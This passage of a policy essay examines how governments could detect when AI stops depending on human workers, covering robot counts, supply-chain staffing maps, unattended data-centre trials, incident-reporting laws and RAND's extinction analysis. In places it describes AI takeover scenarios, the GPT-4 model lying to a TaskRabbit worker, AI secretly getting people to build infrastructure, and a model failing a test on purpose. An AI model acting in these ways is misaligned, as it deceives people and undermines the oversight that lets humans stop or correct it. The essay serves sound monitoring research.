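Satellite images of factory car parks might help a little in detecting the change. For years, investors have bought satellite counts of the cars outside shops to estimate sales before the shops report them. An analyst could count the cars outside factories in the same way. If a plant kept shipping as much as before while its car park emptied, machines would probably have taken over some of the work. But the car park would also empty if the company started running a bus for its workers or moved its operators to a control room in another city.

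Large-scale evidence is better at ruling independence out than at confirming it. In 2026 there are far too few capable robots to replace the tens of millions of people AI probably needs, and no plausible secret fleet could make up the difference. That is a strong reason to believe that AI still depends on humans. If there were a hundred million robots, a count would show only that independence had become possible, and analysts would need evidence from inside the factories to tell whether AI had actually become independent. A count would also miss microscopic machines and a small group of salvaging robots that might rebuild industry after people were gone.

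### Operating, repairing and expanding

Of the three levels of independence, operation is the one where a change is most likely to go unnoticed. A data centre that stops needing people to run its existing equipment does not need a new building, and only a few dozen people might leave. The change could also be sudden at any one site, because better software might be enough. The owner would know but might not tell anyone. Outsiders would lose little by learning late, since the site would still need spare parts from other people.

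An observer might announce years too early that AI no longer depends on humans, because a site that makes repairs with stored spare parts can look like one that makes its own. Outsiders can see the factories needed to make the parts, so they would have a fair idea of whether the equipment existed, but a poor idea of whether it still needed people.

At the level of expansion, the world would very probably notice something. AI systems that could build more chips, robots and power stations would need a large and growing industry, which would be hard to hide even from people who did not care about AI. The exact crossing could still go unrecorded, because workers would probably still be in the factories and total output would look the same just before and just after it. Observers might realistically hope to know when AI had advanced enough that expansion without people might be possible, but they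 might then argue for several years about whether it actually was.

Knowing the range of possible dates might be enough to address the risk of human extinction, because a government that acted at the start of that range would not need the exact date. If it insisted on proof before acting, the proof would probably come too late.

### When AI directs the workers

All of these arguments treat the end of human help as the threshold to watch for, but AI could run much of the economy while people still did the physical work. Forethought expects a stage of AI-directed labour before robot factories, in which AI would advise workers in real time and coordinate large groups of them on complicated projects.

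Forethought guesses that output would rise tenfold. It assumes that individual workers would become about twice as productive and that better organisation would make firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double, because AI would have taken over office work and many people would need other jobs. These multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds down to ten, and it says it is uncertain about all three. This stage needs better AI but not better robots, so it could spread quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

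In this stage more people would work for AI, but it would no longer need their mental labour, which would make each worker easier to replace. Anyone who measured dependence by counting workers would miss this and conclude that AI needed people more than ever.

People can stop AI by refusing to work only if those who still agree to work are too few. Suppose that AI needs m people and that M people are able to do the job. A refusal succeeds if the share of them who refuse is greater than

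1 − m ÷ M

The figures in the table are illustrative, apart from the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion.

| Who AI needs | Number needed (m) | Number able to do the work (M) | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 100,000 | 120,000 | 17% |
| Workers who follow instructions | 10 million | 3.6 billion | 99.7% |
| Workers who follow instructions | 1,000 | 3.6 billion | 99.99997% |

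A strike by a sixth of the specialists would be enough to stop AI, even though it needs only 100,000 of them. If AI needed ten million people but any adult could do the work by following instructions through an earpiece, almost everyone on Earth would have to refuse. Humans would lose control mostly because the work required less skill, and much less because it required fewer people.

The table overstates the problem in one respect, because people have to be where the work is. A mine in a remote part of Chile cannot quickly draw on 3.6 billion workers. If everyone near the mine refused, AI would have to persuade others to travel there. Governments could also arrest people who worked for a hostile AI, or cut off its electricity. These obstacles are stronger when AI needs millions of people in thousands of places than when it needs a few thousand in one.

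AI might not have to coerce people to work for it, since most people work for pay and many do not know much about who ultimately employs them. In a test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. A researcher operated the browser for it, so the model was far from hiring staff on its own. But the worker did not know the job was for an AI, and a larger organisation could divide its work into tasks that seem just as harmless.

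Cotra and Lee disagree about whether AI would ever depend on only a few thousand people. If Lee is right that the number would fall quickly from millions to zero, AI would have little time to rely on a small group of coerced or willing people, and its earlier dependence on millions would be hard to hide. If Cotra is right, a few thousand people might keep AI running for years. In Planned Obsolescence she mentions *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI secretly gets people to build some of the infrastructure it needs.

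The point when all human help ends is the right threshold for judging whether AI could survive without humanity. It comes too late for judging whether people could still stop AI by refusing to work, because a refusal could become hopeless while tens of millions of people were still working and humanoid robots were still rare. Workers would see that change but might not think it worth mentioning. Warehouse workers have for years followed instructions from software, given over headsets, about which shelf to go to and how many boxes to pick up.

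## What a monitoring system would have to do

In 1947, Eisenhower made one organisation responsible for detecting foreign atomic explosions, two years before the first Soviet test. No government has publicly given anyone the job of detecting when AI no longer depends on humans.

The nearest American counterpart is the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump created on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult critical infrastructure providers, among others. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*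 (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that the force has commissioned a study of three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and model control. The study could include a count of the people who keep power stations running, but it will more likely look at how AI might damage the stations.

### A map of who is still needed

Cotra asked for a map of AI production that would record what people and robots each do at every step, and how the minimum number of people needed changes over time. She suggested starting with how much of the physical work at TSMC and the power plants is automated today.

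Dividing yearly spending on data centres by yearly output per worker gives a rough headcount for the whole supply chain, even without the map. This works because the price of a finished data centre is the sum of what people and companies earned at every stage, from the miners' wages to the chip makers' profits. Suppose AI companies spend $1 trillion a year. That would imply 33 million people at the worldwide average output of about $30,000 per worker, or 6 million at the American average of about $180,000. Many of the people in this chain work in rich countries with expensive machines, so the real figure may be nearer ten million than thirty, which is at the low end of Cotra's guess of tens of millions.

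Most of that spending is on new sites, so a smaller workforce could keep the existing ones running. But the estimate leaves out everyone who feeds and houses the workers.

The map would have to show which jobs matter most, and a total doesn't show that. The table is part of such a map, with invented numbers.

| Step | People working now | Fewest who could keep it going | Time to train a replacement | Time before AI lost computing power if they all left |
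|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running power grids | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1–2 years | days |
| Repairing data centres | 100,000 | 30,000 | months | weeks |
| Winding transformers | 50,000 | 20,000 | 2–3 years | months |
| Maintaining chip factories | 200,000 | 80,000 | 5 years | years |

The third column adds up to 230,000. If robots took over most of the work in chip factories and only 10,000 people had to stay, the total would fall by 30%, but a strike by grid workers would still stop AI as quickly as before. If robots took over the grids instead, the total would fall by 43%, and people would lose their fastest way of stopping AI. Someone tracking only the total would see fairly similar declines in the two cases.

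The third column would also be the hardest to fill in, because payrolls record only the second. Some companies have a rough figure in their plans for strikes and epidemics, which list the staff who must still come in. Those plans usually cover only weeks and assume that suppliers are still working, so the mapmakers would have to treat the figures as lower limits.

### Trials without staff

A more direct test is to remove the people for a set period and see what happens. No company has publicly reported doing this with an AI data centre, though IT Brew (2026) reports that the industry is moving towards fewer people on site and more remote monitoring. Michael Gale, of the database company EnterpriseDB, told IT Brew that AI would take over tasks with repeatable patterns, such as rebooting systems, and leave the crises to people. If he is right, a month without staff or a crisis would prove little,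 because the work that needs people would not have come up.

The testers would have to cause some failures themselves, for example by cutting the outside power, disabling a cooling pump or unplugging cables without telling the operator in advance. They would also have to decide what may cross the boundary of the site. Customers' data would have to be allowed through, but instructions from technicians at another site would count as human labour. Inspectors monitoring the doors and network connections could record both, along with every delivery of spare parts.

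The length of the trial limits what it can show about rare faults. If a kind of fault never occurs during n years of operation, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about

3 ÷ n per year

Suppose ten data centres each run for six months without staff, and none has a fault that its machines cannot handle. That is five years of operation in total, so such faults could still happen at each site as often as once every 20 months. Showing that they happen less than once in ten years at each site would take 30 years of operation in total without one, for example 60 sites running for six months each.

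The testers could also count how often the machines needed help. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha and Phorncharoenmusikul, 2025) proposes such a measure for software, the proportion of tasks that a system completes without requiring human intervention. The measure was designed partly to expose products sold as AI in which hidden workers do much of the job. Such products scored 0.38, while systems built to the paper's own standard scored 0.85.

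The effect of a score of 0.85 would depend on the site and on which tasks failed. At a site with 100,000 GPUs that has to replace 25 a day, robots that managed 85% of the replacements would leave about four a day undone, and after a year about 1.4% of the GPUs would be out of service. The owner might hardly notice. But if the 15% that robots failed to do included work on the main transformer, the site could lose all its power in one afternoon. The trial would have to report which tasks failed as well as how many.

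A site that passes has shown that it could operate for that long, with those faults and those spare parts. To test repair more fully, the testers would have to include the factory that makes the parts and the power station that supplies both the site and the factory. Each expansion of the test would cost more and involve more companies, and testing the whole supply chain is not feasible.

A failed test should change an observer's mind less than a pass, because a failure is harder to interpret. The machines might fail for a trivial reason, such as a door that only a person can open, and the owner could fix that in a day. A model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose.

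The strongest objection to such trials is that preparing for them would build the capability they are meant to detect. To pass, a company would have to buy robots, redesign its equipment, and find every small task that people do without thinking. The trial would give the company a list of what it still had to automate.

This objection is weaker if companies will race to automate anyway, as Cotra expects, because trials at a few data centres would then add little. The Americans avoided the problem when they tested filters on debris from Operation Sandstone, because they already planned to explode those bombs. Monitors could likewise use unstaffed periods that would happen regardless, such as storms, strikes and overnight runs at lights-out factories. They could also run trials at short notice, so that owners had no time to prepare and the results reflected existing equipment. The objection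 is much more serious for a trial that combined robot factories, mines and chip plants, because nobody has yet assembled those into one system that runs without people.

### Watching from outside

Some monitoring does not need a company's cooperation. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images and building permits, partly by identifying the cooling equipment. This works because almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. If a site has 200 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, it can use about 400 megawatts of electricity. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, including the equipment around it, that is enough for 200,000 GPUs.

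From there an analyst could estimate how much repair work the site needs. If 9% of the GPUs failed permanently each year, about 49 would need replacing each day. At two hours each, that is 98 hours of work a day, or about 12 people on eight-hour shifts. If the site employed fewer technicians than that, machines would probably be doing some of the repairs. But the method would not work well for data centres, because a dozen people are easy to miss in a site's headcount and the failure rate is uncertain by a factor of three.

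Comparing satellite images with payroll statistics would work better for construction, which can take thousands of people at a single site. If 300 workers built a one-gigawatt site, the images would show the building and the payroll data would show the shortfall in workers.

Those statistics are delayed and incomplete, though. The American government's most detailed count of jobs by industry and county comes out about five months after the period it covers. It also leaves out figures that would reveal an individual employer's staffing, so it may give no figure for data centre jobs in a county with only one data centre.

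Spending on training workers is another sign, because it reflects what companies expect to need later. According to CSIS, Google announced $10 million for training electricians in April 2025, and the electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade. American electricians usually train for four or five years, so the union is counting on jobs for them in the 2030s. Google's grant is weaker evidence because it is tiny for a company of its size. A collapse in apprenticeships while construction kept growing would be more informative than either announcement.

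Current robot counts are too inconsistent to serve as an alarm. A monitoring system would have to track how many robots are in working order and what jobs they do, and shipment figures include neither. Chinese firms make nearly all humanoid robots, so Chinese export records could show how many robots other countries are buying, but they would leave out robots that stay in China.

### What companies already have to report

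As of late 2026, several rules require AI developers to report dangerous events. One is California's SB 53, which applies to the largest developers. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, normally every three months (California Legislature).

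The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models sets stricter deadlines. Developers who sign it promise to report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage (European Commission, 2025). They also have to give regulators a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

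The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The six companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Clayton is considering mandatory incident reports. One of his examples was Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

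None of these provisions requires anyone to report that AI could run a power station or a mine without people. The closest ones concern autonomy. According to the European Commission, developers must consider a model's autonomous capabilities when they manage its risks. Companies' own safety frameworks come a little closer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered autonomous replication and automated AI research as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A later edition lists twelve companies with such frameworks. But an AI that could replicate itself would still need people to maintain the computers it runs on.

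These rules also apply to the wrong companies for this purpose. AI developers know what their models do, but mining firms, grid operators and chip makers know whether they still need human workers, so a reporting duty aimed at detecting AI's independence would have to cover them. The reports could be short. Each year, a listed plant would state how many people worked there, the longest time it ran without anyone on site or at the remote controls, and the share of its repairs that machines did. Most plants could get these figures from door logs and maintenance records. The duty would still burden thousands of firms that have done nothing dangerous.

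Researchers have the same bias towards misbehaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on the best warning signs, and notes that detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. Cotra suggests a sign that links behaviour to physical independence. A model that tried to take over today would be trying to become more self-sufficient, so observers could watch for steps towards self-sufficiency. For example, an AI agent might buy spare parts nobody had asked for.

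### The RAND report

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, treated AI's independence from humans as a condition for human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how his team tried to disprove its hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and gases that would overheat the planet.

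The team found that killing everyone would be very hard but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would therefore have to hunt down isolated survivors after society had collapsed, with nobody maintaining the machines it ran on. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, says that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down".

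The team concluded from this that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, access to key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The chance that an AI has all four indicators cannot be higher than the chance that it has any one of them. If analysts could establish that the chance of AI surviving without people was at most 1%, the chance of a successful extinction attempt would also be at most 1%, even if they knew nothing about the AI's goals. Independence from maintainers is the easiest of the four to check from outside, because robots and factories take up space and need electricity, while a goal is hidden inside a model.

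Critics answered that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take power. In May 1940, Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about a thousand people in a country of almost nine million, and the Dutch army surrendered. An AI in control could make people build whatever it still needed to become self-sufficient, even if that took decades. The critics are right about takeover, so the 1% limit applies only to an AI that tried to kill everyone before securing control. Their argument does not refute the RAND team's claim, which was only about whether AI could cause extinction. To cover takeover as well, a monitoring system would have to track how many people AI needs and how easily it could replace them.

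Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and the risk is highly uncertain. He prefers measures that would help anyway, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, improving pandemic surveillance and doing AI safety research.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, uses models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators that are meant to be measurable. Ecologists have mathematics for whether a population can sustain itself, which is close to the question of whether AI still depends on humans. But ecologists can count births and deaths in the wild, and nobody can yet observe AI systems sustaining themselves without people.

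### Adding up the evidence

No single source is likely to settle the matter, so a monitoring system would have to combine several weak ones. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance that AI no longer depends on humans, or odds of 1 to 99. They then see a sign that is 20 times more likely to appear if AI no longer depends on humans than if it still does. The odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If a second, statistically independent sign of the same strength appears, the odds rise to 400 to 99, or about 80%.

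| Starting probability | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |

At a 17% probability that AI is independent, a government would not want to announce anything, but it might well pay for inspections or an unattended trial. The first sign could be a statistic, such as falling employment at transformer factories whose output kept rising, and the second could come from an unattended trial. Suppose these two signs have raised the probability to 80%, and the site then fails. If such a failure had a 20% chance of happening with independent AI and a 95% chance otherwise, the probability would drop to about 46%.

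The result depends heavily on whether the signs are independent of each other. If both come from one company's claims about its robots, the second adds very little. Suppose the first sign has appeared, and the second is only twice as likely to appear if AI no longer depends on humans as it is if AI still does. The probability then reaches 29% instead of 80%. In 1949 the Navy's rainwater and the Air Force's filters came much closer to being independent.

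The figure of 20 is also an assumption. To find the real figure, analysts would need to know how often the sign appears when AI is independent and how often it appears when AI is not. Nobody can measure the first rate yet, but analysts can measure the second today, because AI still depends on humans and every alarm is therefore false. Once AI became independent, they could no longer be sure which alarms were false. The Air Force learned how little a Geiger counter alert meant from 111 alerts that had other causes. Analysts who started now would find, for instance, that data centres with no permanent staff have existed since 2011, so counting them would set off the alarm constantly.

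### A job kept for people

Governments could create a signature instead of looking for one, by reserving one indispensable step in the chain for people. AI could not become independent until somebody automated that step, so inspectors would only have to watch that step.

Choosing which step to reserve for people would be difficult. If people ran the quartz mines and stopped work, AI could use stored quartz. If they assembled the lithography machines and stopped, the existing machines would go on printing chips for years. Stopping work on the electricity grid would have a much faster effect, and North American rules already require human operators there. But thousands of control rooms around the world are harder to inspect than one mine.

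A rule can also keep people employed without keeping them necessary. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, and its attendants have kept their jobs for more than seventy years, although drivers elsewhere manage without them. If robots learned to run a grid while the law still required human operators, AI would already be independent under Cotra's definition, and the reserved step would give no signal. To prevent this, governments would have to stop anyone from developing machines that could do the job, as well as from using them. That might be possible if each job takes its own specialised machine, as Lee expects, but it would be nearly impossible if general-purpose robots learn most jobs at about the same time, as Cotra expects.

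Commercial pressure against the rule would depend on how much the people slowed production. Paying 10,000 people $100,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of the spending of an industry that spends $1 trillion a year. Companies could easily afford that. But if the same people delayed 5% of the industry's output, the cost would be about $50 billion, and companies would lobby hard for an exemption or move to a country without the rule. The step reserved for people would therefore have to be essential but quick to carry out.

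The legal reasons for keeping a person in place may also weaken. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers company directors who must check work such as tax calculations. If AI did the work better than specialists, the directors could probably meet their duties without having a person verify it, so the need for human oversight would shrink as AI improved. A grid company could make the same argument about its control room, and the argument would be hard to rebut after a few years without an error.

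A weaker rule might last longer. Governments could let companies automate any step but require notice before they removed the last people from a listed step. The notice would not prove that AI had become independent, and a company might file it years after its machines became able to do the job, but it would at least make the date of the company's decision public. In countries that did not adopt the rule, observers would still have only satellite images and trade records to monitor mines and factories.
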